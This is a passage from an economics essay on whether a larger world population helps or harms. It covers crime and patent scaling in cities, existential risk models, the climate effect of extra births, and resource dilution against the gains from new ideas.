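McDonagh doubts that tyrants are exceptional. He describes Hitler and Caligula as ordinary fools who happened to control a state, whereas Einstein's talent was rare. Another of Caplan's readers suggested that if Hitler had never lived, Goebbels or someone similar might have done equal harm. If so, extra births hardly affect the supply of tyrants, because there are always plenty of candidates. The same argument applies to inventors, as with the two simultaneous inventions of the telephone, but the growth models already account for this through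 the duplication parameter. Strengthening courts and elections would be a better safeguard against tyrants than reducing the number of births.

### Crime and terrorism

Researchers have measured how crime grows with the size of cities. They usually fit the equation

number of crimes = constant × population^k

Oliveira (2020), in *More crime in cities?*, cites an estimate that serious crime in the United States scales with city population to the power of 1.16, which means a city with twice as many people has about 2.2 times as many serious crimes. Oliveira also compares theft and burglary in 12 countries. Theft rose faster than population in nine of the 11 countries with data on it, while burglary showed no clear departure from proportionality in seven of ten. *Modeling the origin of urban output scaling laws* (2017) reports that murders also rise faster than population in American cities,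 though some other crimes do not.

Invention also grows faster than city population. *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008) gives an exponent of 1.27 for new patents, and *Urban geography and scaling of contemporary Indian cities* gives about 1.53 for India.

| | Exponent k | Change per person in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crime, United States | 1.16 | +12% |
| Theft, nine countries | 1.10 to 1.67 | +7% to +59% |
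| New patents, United States | 1.27 | +21% |
| New patents, India | 1.53 | +44% |

In the United States, then, patents rise somewhat faster with city size than serious crime does. This weakly supports Simon's side, but the exponents are too imprecise to be strong evidence. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* finds that patents rise faster than population when the sample includes every city above 10,000 people. When it includes only cities above 50,000, the data are also consistent with patents rising in proportion to population.

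Criminologists have several explanations for the pattern in crime. People in large cities meet more potential victims, and strangers are less able to restrain each other's behavior. The sociologist Claude Fischer argued in 1975 that a large population also gives people with unusual interests enough company to form a subculture, and that some subcultures encourage crime. This is the same reasoning as Crawford's argument about niches, applied to interests that most people want to discourage.

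City data can only imperfectly predict the effects of a larger world population, because inventors and thieves both move to cities. The extra billion people might also live in new cities no larger than today's. If they instead made every city 12% larger and the exponents for American cities held, serious crime per person would rise by about 1.8% and patents per person by about 3.1%.

Over longer periods, other influences have mattered far more than population size. Historians estimate that England's murder rate fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to about 1 in the twentieth, while the country's population grew roughly tenfold.

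Terrorism seems to grow roughly in proportion to population. *The Ambiguous Effect of Population Size on the Prevalence of Terrorism* finds that countries with more people suffer more terrorism in total, but that population is unrelated to terrorism per person. Jetter and Stadelmann (2019), in *Terror per Capita*, studied 162 countries from 1970 to 2015 and found that the other factors associated with terrorism also changed substantially when they counted it per person.

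These results mostly describe ordinary attacks. The worst attacks are rare but cause a large share of all deaths, so a few decades of data can badly understate the danger. An attack that devastated a whole civilization would not appear in the data.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Suppose each person has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe from which civilization never recovers. The chance that at least one of N people does so is

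1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^N

This puts the risk of catastrophe at about 0.8% for eight billion people and 1.6% for sixteen billion. Adding one billion people to today's population raises the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Good inventions can't make up for such a catastrophe afterwards, because it destroys their benefits too.

The extra risk could still be worth taking. American regulators value preventing one expected death at about $13 million, so 0.1 percentage points of additional risk is equivalent to a one-time cost of about $13,000 per person. The eventual 3.7% gain from a billion people's ideas would be worth about $2,200 a year to someone who earns $60,000. Once those ideas have arrived, the gain easily outweighs the risk if we count only people alive at the time, but the risk may matter more if we also count the generations who would never be born after a catastrophe.

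The one-in-a-trillion figure is invented, and a person's chance of causing catastrophe depends on the technology available. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, civilization will eventually be extremely likely to be devastated, unless governments become far better at preventing dangerous acts and at cooperating with each other. He is unsure whether the hypothesis is true, and thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far by luck.

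Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction regardless of the punishment. A rate of one in a million would mean about 8,250 such people today, as many as there are geniuses by Crawford's definition. Most of them lack the means. Another billion people would raise the number to about 9,250, but if a new technology gave any one of them the power to destroy civilization, 8,250 would already be enough. The extra billion would make a difference only if destroying civilization took more than 8,250 attackers but no more than 9,250.

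We don't know how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe with a future technology. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so that needing one to ten attackers is about as probable as needing a hundred to a thousand. On that assumption, halving the number of dangerous people from 8,250 would reduce the risk by about 8%, which is within his rough estimate of 5–10%. Adding a billion people would raise it by about 1.3%. In the one-in-a-trillion example, the risk rose by 12%, in line with the population, because that example assumes a catastrophe requires a rare individual, whereas Bostrom worries about a technology that makes thousands of existing people dangerous at once.

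If Bostrom is right about this, fewer births would be a very weak defence. He looks instead to closer policing, stronger global governance and slowing the most dangerous lines of research. He acknowledges that surveillance and global government could have very serious downsides.

### Faster progress through dangerous periods

A larger population would also have more researchers, who would make new discoveries faster, or draw balls faster from what Bostrom calls the urn of invention. Some of those discoveries could be dangerous, but the same researchers can develop protection against them, and a richer society may be willing to spend more on that protection.

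Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put these effects into an economic model. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss. In the model, the yearly risk is

constant × C^p ÷ H^q

C is the world's total consumption and H its total spending on safety. He uses totals because the danger from nuclear weapons or escaped pathogens depends on their total number, not the number per person. If the population doubles while incomes and the share of spending on safety stay the same, C and H both double, and the yearly risk changes by a factor of 2^(p − q). The risk rises by about 7% if p exceeds q by 0.1, falls by about 7% if q exceeds p by 0.1, and doesn't change if they are equal. Nobody has good estimates of p and q for catastrophes that have never happened.

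The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the most worrying risks probably come from technology rather than consumption, according to a *Summary* of his paper. In a new paper also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let technology raise the risk directly and still find that faster progress can make long-run survival more likely. Suppose civilization must pass through a stage of technology with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts a century, the total risk is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts only fifty years and the total risk is about 4.9%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, so risk may rise at first and later fall.

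Faster technological growth doesn't reduce risk if the danger comes from each new experiment rather than from the time between experiments, because doing the same experiments in half the time leaves the total risk unchanged. Faster growth can even be harmful if protection doesn't speed up with it. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve only with the passage of time while dangerous technology accelerates, and survival goes from possible to impossible. The 2025 version of their paper concludes that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically positive, because a world that already has dangerous technology doesn't become safe by stopping growth.

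They study faster technology, not larger populations, but the idea production function lets us combine the two. With λ = 1, doubling the population halves the time spent at each stage of technology. If the danger comes from individuals acting alone, the yearly risk doubles, so the total risk over the stage stays the same. If it comes from a fixed number of governments, the yearly risk may stay the same, in which case the total risk halves. With λ = 0.75, progress speeds up less, so the total risk from individuals rises by about 19%, while the risk from governments falls by about 41%. Counting risk per life instead of per year changes the comparison.

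By this calculation, the larger population is better only if the dangerous stage ends. If technology keeps getting more dangerous and protection never catches up, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a larger population probably reaches it sooner.

### Comparing destructive power with protection

The strength of Daly's objection depends mainly on whether the destructive power of one person or a small group is rising faster than everyone else's ability to protect themselves. The number of violent individuals hardly mattered when it took an army to kill a million people, but it would matter a great deal if one person could do it, at least until there were enough such individuals to make disaster nearly certain.

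Researchers could track both quantities. For destructive power, they could estimate how many people and how much money and training it took to cause a given loss of life at different dates, though they would have good reason not to publish the details. For protection, they could measure how often the authorities stop serious plots and how quickly a vaccine follows the discovery of a new disease, which took decades for many older diseases but less than a year for Covid-19. They could also study near misses, such as false alarms of nuclear attack and accidental releases from laboratories, because these happen often enough to count and people survive to study them.

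## How much a larger population would warm the climate

We can estimate the warming from a larger population because we know roughly how much carbon dioxide people emit and how quickly that amount is changing. The most detailed estimate comes from Budolfson and colleagues' comparison of a shrinking and a stable world population, revised in December 2025. In their main scenario, the stable world has about six billion more people by 2200 than the shrinking one, but is only 0.08°C warmer.

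The larger population adds little warming, even though it becomes nearly twice the size of the smaller one, because emissions per person fall to about zero by 2200 on the path Budolfson and colleagues assume. Most of the carbon dioxide that people ever emit enters the air while the two populations are still about the same size.

### Slow births and falling emissions

Kuruc (2026) estimates in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* that about three-quarters of the Americans who will be alive in 2050 are already alive. If births fell by 10% from now on, the country's population in 2050 would be only 2.5% smaller than otherwise, and most of the missing people would be too young to work. Dean Spears, who wrote the larger study with Kuruc and others, also told WUSF (2025) that population is slow to change.

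A short formula shows what this delay does to emissions. Suppose emissions per person fall by d a year and population grows by g a year, where g is negative if the population shrinks. If E₀ is today's annual emissions, then emissions t years from now are

E₀ × e^(−(d − g)t)

and adding up all future years gives

future emissions = E₀ ÷ (d − g)

The sum is finite only if d is larger than g, which means that emissions per person must fall faster than the population grows.

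In Budolfson and colleagues' example, emissions per person fall by 1.8% a year, slightly slower than they fell in the United States between 2000 and 2020. The population shrinks by 0.2% a year, from 8 billion now to about 5.5 billion in 2200. Total emissions therefore fall by about 2% a year. If E₀ is today's annual emissions, future emissions add up to E₀ ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of emissions at today's rate. People have already emitted about the same amount, so the all-time total is about 100 years of emissions at today's rate.

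If the population stays constant instead, future emissions are E₀ ÷ 0.018, or about 56 years' worth. That is 11% more, and it raises the all-time total by just under 6%. Budolfson and colleagues report 10% and 5% because they use a linear approximation. Keeping the population constant would take about 12% more births worldwide, while the studies they cite suggest that paying parents a tenth of a year's household income per birth would add at most about 4%.

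The table shows the formula's results for other rates of decline in emissions per person. As before, the comparison is between a constant population and one shrinking by 0.2% a year. The warming figures are based on a standard estimate in climate science, about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Yearly fall in emissions per person | Rise in future emissions | Rise in all-time total | Extra warming |
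|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 7% | 3% | 0.04°C |
| 1.8% | 11% | 6% | 0.10°C |
| 0.8% | 25% | 17% | 0.43°C |

For the slowest of these cases, Budolfson and colleagues estimate that the all-time total would rise by only 10%, but the formula gives 17%. The effect of population therefore grows quickly as progress on emissions slows.

In the middle row, the constant population takes about 50 years to become 10% larger than the shrinking one, and by then emissions per person have fallen by about 60%. If an extra billion people appeared today instead, and the whole population then shrank by 0.2% a year, future emissions would rise by about 12%. That is slightly more than the increase in the middle row, even though the constant population there is more than 40% larger than the shrinking one by 2200.

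Casey and Galor found that lower fertility would cut Nigeria's yearly emissions by 35% by 2100. Budolfson and colleagues say this figure may be correct but is misleading, because a cut in one late year's emissions may be small compared with all the emissions before and after it.

### The full model

For a more realistic estimate, Budolfson and colleagues altered DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate by the economist William Nordhaus. In DICE, workers and machines produce output, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming destroys part of the output. They made three changes:

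- Productivity grows faster when there are more workers, following the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3.1.
- Only people of working age produce anything, whereas the original model counts everyone as a worker.
- Emissions from deforestation and other land use rise in proportion to population.

In this estimate, emissions per dollar of output follow the same path whatever the population size. The estimate therefore leaves out any clean technology that the additional people would invent, so it probably somewhat overstates how much a larger population would harm the climate.

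On the depopulation path, the world follows the UN's 2022 medium projection until 2100, and fertility then settles at 1.66 births per woman. On the stabilization path, fertility jumps immediately to 2.04 in every country where it would otherwise be lower, and the population levels off at about 13.5 billion. Even with this unrealistic jump, the population gap between the two paths doesn't exceed 10%, or roughly a billion people, until 2080. It reaches 17% in 2100 and 90% in 2200.

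| Emissions path | Warming by 2200, depopulation | Warming by 2200, stabilization | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid cuts, to near zero by about 2050 | about 2°C | about 2°C | under 0.001°C |
| Current policies | 4.17°C | 4.25°C | 0.08°C |
| Current policies, with 11 separate regions | 4.17°C | 4.29°C | 0.12°C |
| Very slow cuts | 5.89°C | 6.36°C | 0.47°C |

The "current policies" path reaches nearly 3.5°C by 2100, so it isn't optimistic. The regional version reflects that most of the extra births happen in countries with above-average emissions per person, such as China. A 2023 draft by Budolfson and colleagues put the main difference at 0.05°C, so the estimate has changed a little but remains small.

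Productivity is about 3% higher on the stabilization path in 2100 and more than 10% higher in 2200. The gain grows slowly because ideas take a long time to accumulate. With the usual elasticity of 0.32, a population 90% larger would eventually raise productivity by about 23%. The working-age share of the population also ends up about 5% higher, because a stable population has proportionally fewer retirees than a shrinking one.

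For the first few decades, income per person is lower than on the depopulation path, until enough of the extra children have grown up and started work. Budolfson and colleagues don't combine the early losses and later gains into a single figure, because that would require deciding how much the distant future matters. At a discount rate of 3% a year, for example, a dollar in 2200 is worth about one cent in 2050, so the early losses could easily outweigh the later gains.

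### How small the gain from ideas could be

Warming of 4.25°C is 1.9% more than 4.17°C. Damage in DICE grows roughly with the square of warming, so the damage rises by less than 4%. If climate damage took 10% of output, the extra warming would take another 0.4% of output. With 90% more people, a population–productivity elasticity of less than 0.01 would offset that loss.

Budolfson and colleagues compare this with estimates of at least 0.3, which gives a thirtyfold margin. That margin is too large for the year 2200, because most of the long-run gain won't have arrived by then. A 10% gain from 90% more people corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.15, which gives a margin that is still large, at about fifteenfold.

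The margin shrinks in the worst case. If 5.89°C of warming destroyed 30% of output, and damage again rose with the square of warming, 6.36°C would destroy about 35%. Productivity would have to be about 8% higher to make up for the extra loss, so the gain of just over 10% would barely be enough.

Budolfson and colleagues ran 192 versions of the model to see how much their results depend on their assumptions. The versions combine three emissions paths, two representations of the climate, four estimates of damage, two values of β (3.1 and 4.5), two sources of new ideas (workers or total output) and two assumptions about how emissions respond to population. One damage estimate allows for climate tipping points, and another assumes that each degree of warming slows economic growth by one percentage point a year until people adapt. In all 192 versions, income per person is eventually higher with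 the larger population, even in those where people are poorer in 2100 than they are today.

They aren't 192 independent tests, however, because they all use the same two populations and assume that a larger population or economy produces more ideas. The exercise is strong evidence that the extra warming does little harm compared with the standard estimates of the gain from ideas, but it can't test whether those estimates are right.

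### Why other economists found a larger effect

Population has a larger effect on the climate in two earlier models, and Budolfson and colleagues think this is partly because population changes too fast in them. In Kruse-Andersen's high projection, just over 9 billion people are of working age in 2100, compared with about 7.3 billion at the top of the UN's 95% range. *Fertility and climate change* (Gerlagh, Lupi and Galeotti, 2023) compares futures with 8 billion and 12 billion people in 2060, both outside the UN's range of 9.7 to 10.7 billion for that year.

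Kruse-Andersen's results differ less from theirs than this suggests. In his simulations, when all research was directed to clean technology, stopping population growth lowered carbon dioxide in 2100 by only 24 parts per million. If each doubling of carbon dioxide causes 3°C of warming, that reduction would prevent about 0.2°C of warming in the long run. Both studies therefore find that population has a modest effect on temperature, and in both, the larger population is eventually better off.

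They disagree more about policy. Kruse-Andersen argues that slower population growth would reduce the emissions cuts needed from a carbon tax and might be necessary to keep the tax politically acceptable. In Kruse-Andersen's simulations, the tax needed to stay at 500 parts per million rises much more slowly with low or no population growth. But governments need to cut emissions over the next few decades, which is too soon for lower fertility to reduce the necessary tax much.

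The disagreement with Gerlagh and colleagues is deeper because it also concerns future emissions per person. They estimate that a child born in 2020 causes climate damage worth about 22,000 euros if governments adopt the best carbon tax, which starts at 80 euros a tonne. Emissions then reach zero after 2110. If governments never tax carbon and can only influence family size, the damage is about 88,000 euros per child, and emissions per person keep rising through this century and beyond. That makes d negative in the formula, so the timing argument fails however slowly population changes.

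In that model, technology improves at a fixed rate, so additional children bring no new ideas. In *Climate, technology, family size; on the crossroad between two ultimate externalities*, Gerlagh (2022) included ideas in a separate model and found that an additional child usually benefits other families. The median net benefit is 22,000 euros after counting climate damage at 161 euros per tonne, twice the starting tax in the other model. The match with the earlier cost figure is a coincidence. Across 1,000 sets of assumptions, the middle 90% of results range from a benefit of 69,000 euros to a cost of 21,000 euros.

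But Gerlagh assumes that governments price carbon efficiently. In the model by Gerlagh and colleagues, the absence of a carbon tax adds 66,000 euros to the cost of a child. Subtracting that from the median benefit of 22,000 euros would give a net cost of 44,000 euros. The two models differ too much for this to be a proper estimate, but the calculation is a good reason not to apply the median benefit to a world without serious climate policy.

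### Sharing the cost of removing carbon

The larger population could even end up with a cooler planet if people learn to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. Past emissions are fixed, so each person's share of the cleanup cost is smaller when more people contribute. For example, removing a trillion tonnes at $100 a tonne would cost $100 trillion, which is about $14,000 each for 7 billion people but less than $8,000 each for 13 billion.

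Budolfson and colleagues ran a version of their model in which carbon removal begins to exceed emissions in 2150. They gave the larger and smaller populations the same financial incentive to remove carbon. The larger economy removes more, eventually 17 billion tonnes a year. After about 60 years it has made up for its extra emissions, and from then on the climate is cooler than it would be with the smaller population.

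The argument about sharing costs is sound for carbon dioxide already in the air. But a larger population must also remove its own extra emissions, so the climate stays warmer than it would with a smaller population until about 2210. Later cooling wouldn't bring back species that died out in the meantime. Removal also depends on people choosing to pay for it. Every country benefits from removal wherever it happens, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others, and a larger world population doesn't change that.

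Kuruc applies the same reasoning to sea walls and levees, arguing that they cost the same whether the United States has 100 million people or a billion. That is roughly right for a given stretch of coast, but a larger population might build on more land that needs protection.

He also argues that the environment depends more on rules than on population size. Tiny bands of early humans probably hunted many large mammals to extinction, while some very large populations have cleaned up their air and water. These examples don't show that the same rules would protect nature equally well with twice as many people. Kuruc concedes that a limit on fishing is easier to accept when fewer people have to share the catch.

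More speculatively, he suggests that a shrinking population would do less for the environment because its voters would be older, and older people report less concern about it in surveys. This may be wrong if today's young people stay concerned as they age. His paper also gives the worst-case extra warming as one-third of a degree, less than the 0.47°C in the latest version of the study he wrote with Budolfson and others.

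### Where the result applies

The most important condition is that emissions per person eventually fall to about zero. Suppose they levelled off at one tonne a year, less than a quarter of today's level, because nobody found a cheap way to clean up flying, cement and farming. Six billion extra people would then add 600 billion tonnes per century, or about 0.27°C of warming, for as long as that continued.

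In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, a review of Spears and Geruso's book *After the Spike*, Karpf accuses them of ignoring the chance that the world will miss its climate targets. That criticism doesn't apply to their study with Budolfson, because in its main scenario the world misses those targets by a wide margin. Karpf also distrusts forecasts of fertility a century ahead. That matters less here, because Budolfson and colleagues compare two futures without claiming to know which is likelier. If fertility recovered without intervention, the two populations would differ less, and so would the temperatures.

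Karpf also objects that Elon Musk, a prominent advocate of higher birth rates, gave $10 million for the book authors' research. The study discloses funding from the Musk Foundation. Readers may reasonably want economists with other funding to rerun the full model, but anyone can check the timing argument with the short formula.

Other critics worry about more than the climate. Truthdig's *What Lower Fertility Rates Mean for Climate Change* argues that humanity has already exceeded what the Earth can support, and that a falling population would help reduce demand for energy and resources. Budolfson and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out biodiversity, effects on animals, and air and water pollution other than greenhouse gases. The timing argument may not apply to these harms. Emissions per person can fall to zero, but people will probably always need some land to grow food, so a population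 90% larger in 2200 could still take more habitat from wild species.

Budolfson and colleagues, like Kruse-Andersen, treat the world as a single economy when they estimate the gain from ideas. This assumption matters less in their case because the extra births occur mainly in China and richer regions.

The result concerns births from now on, and Budolfson and colleagues say it would not have held half a century ago. Emissions per person weren't falling then. They rose by 16% between 1970 and 2019, according to Gerlagh and colleagues, while the population more than doubled. With the 1970 population and 2019 emissions per person, the world would have emitted about 18 billion tonnes in 2019 instead of 38 billion.

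## Whether new ideas outrun the sharing of fixed resources

Even if a larger population warms the climate only slightly, it leaves less land, water and metal for each person, which economists call resource dilution. Eden and Kuruc modeled whether the extra people's ideas raise income by more than dilution lowers it. They conclude that the gain is much larger than the loss, but only for resources that someone gets paid for.

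### Two elasticities

Their model starts from an equation for the world's output:

output = A × F(people, machines, natural resources)

A is productivity, as before. If people, machines and natural resources all doubled, output would double too. But the amount of land is fixed, and when only people and machines double, output less than doubles, so output per person falls.

When more people share the same natural resources, income per person falls by an amount that depends on how much production relies on those resources. Eden and Kuruc measure this reliance by the share of the world's income that goes to the owners of farmland, forests and mines, which is about 3%. In a competitive market, owners earn roughly what their resources add to production, so having 1% less of every natural resource would lower output by about 0.03%. Spreading the same resources over 1% more people lowers income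 per person by the same amount.

The share of income that goes to owners of a fixed resource is a sensible measure because it rises as the resource becomes scarcer. Kuruc imagines a world where most people are close to starving because there is too little farmland. They would spend nearly everything they had on food, and much of that money would go to landowners.

The gain from ideas is the population–productivity elasticity, λ/β, which Eden and Kuruc put at about 0.3. The effect of 1% more people on income per person is then

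λ/β − resource share = 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27%

If there were a billion more people today, new ideas would eventually raise income by 3.5%, and sharing fixed resources among more people would lower it by 0.3%, leaving everyone about 3.1% richer.

The extra billion people would lower average income if resources earned more than 30% of all income. In the poor farming economies of Kremer's history, land earned up to a third. At that share, the extra billion's ideas would still add 3.5% to average income, but sharing resources among more people would take away 3.7%, leaving people about 0.4% poorer. Malthus's fear that population growth would make people poorer was therefore reasonable in his time.

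A 2023 version of the paper also accounts for people buying more machines as they get richer. If 40% of income goes to the owners of machines and buildings, this increases the effect of 1% more people from 0.27% to 0.45%. It would magnify a loss in the same way, so it can't change whether the effect is positive or negative.

### The loss comes first

Farmland per person falls as soon as the population grows, but ideas take time to accumulate. The table shows what would happen if a billion working adults joined today's population all at once. It assumes that λ is 1, λ/β is 0.3 and productivity was growing at 1% a year beforehand.

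| Resources' share of income | Immediate change in income | Years until ideas make up the loss | Eventual change in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.3% | 3 | +3.1% |
| 5% | −0.6% | 6 | +2.9% |
| 10% | −1.1% | 14 | +2.3% |
| 20% | −2.3% | 57 | +1.2% |
| 33% | −3.7% | never | −0.4% |

If the billion people are added as babies, the wait is about 25 years longer. With a resource share of 3% or 5%, the loss is still small and ends within a generation or so.

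### What the resource share leaves out

Eden and Kuruc count income from fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. Over the past fifty years, this income has varied between 2.5% and 7.5% of the world's total with no clear trend, although the population doubled. Kuruc uses 5% as a round figure. The share in the United States is below 1%, but that figure is of little use here because, as Weil (2024) explains in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, a rich country that trades depends on the world's resources, not just its own.

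Water is a more serious problem for the estimate. Many farmers pump groundwater for little more than the cost of running the pump. An aquifer that nobody owns earns no income, so it adds nothing to the 3%, even if a region's harvest depends on it. The same is true of wild bees and fish in the open ocean. The true dilution elasticity is therefore higher than 3%, though it would have to be ten times as high to change the sign of the overall effect.

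Nobody knows how much higher it is. In 2014 Robert Costanza and colleagues valued the services of the world's ecosystems at about $125 trillion a year, more than world GDP. Many economists reject that total, partly because it extrapolates from the value of a small loss to the whole of nature. Some of these services are also non-rival. A mangrove forest that shelters a coastal town from storms protects each resident just as well if more people move in, provided they don't cut it down.

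### Resources that are hard to replace

The 3% share could also rise, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can replace natural resources with labour and machines. If the elasticity is 1, the resource share stays the same however scarce resources become. If it is below 1, the share rises as resources become scarcer, and at 0 people cannot replace resources at all.

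The next table shows what would happen, starting from a share of 3%, if natural resources became scarcer relative to labour and machines. The figures in brackets show how 1% more people would then change income per person.

| Elasticity of substitution | Share if relative resources halve | Share if they fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% (+0.27%) | 3% (+0.27%) |
| 0.5 | 6% (+0.24%) | 24% (+0.06%) |
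| 0.25 | 20% (+0.10%) | 97% (−0.67%) |
| 0.2 | 33% (−0.03%) | nearly 100% (−0.70%) |

So the net effect of a larger population changes sign only if resources are very hard to replace or become far scarcer. Eden and Kuruc consider both unlikely. Since 1970, the number of workers and especially machines has grown much faster than the use of farmland, timber, fresh water or wild fish. If resources were hard to replace, their share of income should have risen, but it didn't. They conclude that the elasticity of substitution is about 1.

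That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the flat share depends on inventors continuing to find ways to save scarce resources. John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson showed in 2021 that the share can stay flat even when firms can barely replace energy in the short run, because a high energy price leads inventors to look for ways to save it. Eden and Kuruc cite this work as good news, since it means that ideas can relieve a shortage. But inventors might succeed with copper, which has substitutes, and fail with phosphorus, which crops can't grow without.

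Even if inventions improved labour and machines but never helped save resources, the gain from ideas would fall only from 0.30 to 0.29. However, that calculation assumes the resource share stays at 3%, which is in doubt.

Weil objects to the argument that we need a larger population to invent substitutes before a resource runs out, because the extra inventors also use up the resource. If the amount each person uses depends only on technology, doubling the population halves the time until the resource is gone. The same amount of research takes place before then if λ is 1, and about 16% less if λ is 0.75. A larger population therefore does more research before the resource runs out only if λ is above 1, meaning that researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. This objection doesn't apply to farmland, which people can use again every year.

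### Studies that count only the cost

J. Vernon Henderson, Weil and colleagues estimated how much each country's income is limited by natural resources that can't be moved, such as farmland. They found that projected population growth this century would lower incomes more than climate change would, even in an extreme climate scenario. As Eden and Kuruc point out, their model leaves out any effect of population on technology, so it doesn't show whether new ideas would make up for the loss.

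For some countries, however, the omission hardly matters. If a fifth of Niger's income came from land, the expected doubling of its population would lower income per person by about 13%, and the extra people's ideas would offset only a tiny part of that loss. Population growth can therefore raise the world's average income while making the poorest farmers poorer.

Henning Bohn and Charles Stuart calculated the harm that a birth does to others when governments cap greenhouse gas emissions (*Calculation of a Population Externality*, 2015). Under a fixed cap, everyone else has to emit less to make room for an extra person, so the birth adds no warming. The cap makes the atmosphere a limited resource that people must share, much like farmland. In a 2011 version of the paper, they estimated the harm per child at 5% of a parent's lifetime income just after the cap begins and 21% in the long run.

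Those costs are large only if the right to emit stays valuable. If clean energy becomes cheap, sharing that right with more people costs almost nothing. Bohn and Stuart's calculation also leaves out the value of any new ideas the child might have, including ideas about clean energy.

### Weil's estimate for the United States

Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, accounts for natural resources and technological progress, along with support for children and the elderly, investment in machines and buildings, and government debt. He finds that continued low fertility would probably lower American living standards, but only slightly and after a long delay. Raising fertility back to replacement would first make people worse off for several decades.

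This is weak support for Eden and Kuruc, because the small loss may have nothing to do with ideas. Using South Korean death rates, Weil (2024) calculated that each person in a population shrinking by 2% a year could consume 7.5% less than a person in a stable one, because more people would be old. Most American births also barely change the world's supply of ideas and resources, since the country has only about 4% of the world's people. Weil's result is more useful as a warning about timing.

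### Whether better farming spares land

New ideas may raise average income by more than sharing fixed resources lowers it, without reducing the demand for land. At today's diets and yields, another billion people would require 12% more farmland. If their ideas eventually made land 3.5% more productive, the same gain as in the rest of the economy, the world would still need about 8% more farmland. Higher incomes would raise that figure, because richer people tend to eat more meat.

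Since 1961, farmers have more than tripled the world's cereal harvest while using less than a fifth more land for cereals. Without this rise in yields, feeding today's population would have meant turning far more forest and grassland into farmland.

But better crops also make food cheaper, so people eat more of it and farmers in some places find it worth clearing new fields. James Stevenson and colleagues (2013) allowed for this when they estimated how much land the improved crop varieties of the Green Revolution had saved. They concluded that without those varieties the world would have had 18–27 million hectares more cropland in 2004, an increase of less than 2%. Peter Potapov and colleagues (2022) analysed satellite images and found that cropland still grew by 9% between 2003 and 2019, and that about half of the new fields replaced natural vegetation.

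Scarcity may direct more research towards farming than the 3.5% figure allows for. *Global Population Growth, Technology, and Malthusian Constraints* (Lanz, Dietz and Swanson, 2014) models population, technology and land conversion together from 1960 to 2100. In its projections, demand for food rises by almost 70% between 2010 and 2050, but farmland levels off at about 10% above its 2010 area. Most of the extra food comes from better technology and more machinery.

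That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the extra people are harmless, because a smaller population could use the same improvements to return fields to forest. The extra billion people would have to raise yields 12% above what they would otherwise be to leave as much wild land as there would have been without them. That is over three times the standard estimate of their effect on productivity.

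Diet could make a bigger difference than either. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated in 2018 that giving up animal products altogether would reduce the world's farmland by 76%. If the savings are proportional, replacing about a seventh of animal products with plants would free enough land for another billion people.

### Extinct species

When a species dies out because farmers cleared its habitat, GDP may not fall. It may even rise, since the new field produces something to sell.

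The world has about 4.8 billion hectares of farmland, so 8% more would be around 400 million hectares. Clearing forest for all of it would shrink the world's forests by about a tenth. Ecologists often assume that the number of species in a habitat is proportional to its area raised to the power of 0.25. By that rule, a rough estimate is that about 2.5% of forest species would eventually die out.

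This estimate is probably too high on average, because some new farmland would replace grassland, and Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in 2011 that the rule overestimates extinctions. It could be too low if farmers mainly cleared tropical forests, where far more species live. The 3.1% gain in income is worth about $465 a year to someone with an average output of $15,000. Some people would gladly accept the extinctions in exchange for that gain and others would be appalled, and we can't determine who is right from Eden and Kuruc's two elasticities.

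They do consider a version of the model where the health of nature raises output directly, for example because wild plants suggest new medicines. Their result doesn't change, but only because they assume that people take the same total amount from nature whatever the size of the population, which leaves nature equally healthy in both worlds. That assumption describes a world that already has excellent environmental rules, so the result doesn't show what would happen in ours.

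Surveys can partly fill the gap by asking what people would pay to save whales they will never see. But the answers still measure only what whales are worth to people. Someone who thinks a species matters for its own sake won't take a low survey figure as proof that losing it is acceptable. Weil notes that giving weight to other species makes the best human population smaller, by an amount that depends on the weight.

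### Thresholds

A small increase in demand can also do disproportionate damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sea can hold 100 million tonnes of fish and the stock collapses if it falls below 20 million. Under the regeneration equation that Eden and Kuruc borrow from Dasgupta, the fish could replace at most 10.5 million tonnes a year, so a yearly catch of 10 million tonnes could continue forever.

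If 12% more people catch 12% more fish, the stock starts to shrink. The decline is slow at first, so fishing looks as good as ever for a decade or more, but the stock passes the point of collapse after about 28 years. If the original catch had been 9 million tonnes, the same increase would have been sustainable.

A catch limit of 10 million tonnes would prevent the collapse with either population, though each person in the larger population would get 11% less fish. Eden and Kuruc assume that governments manage resources this way. When they relax the assumption, they find that 1% more people would have to destroy roughly 9% of the world's usable resources to cancel the gain from ideas. They think this is unlikely unless nature is close to a tipping point. That is true for resources as a whole, but many fisheries and aquifers could collapse before the world's total resources fell that much.

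### Which estimates would decide the sign

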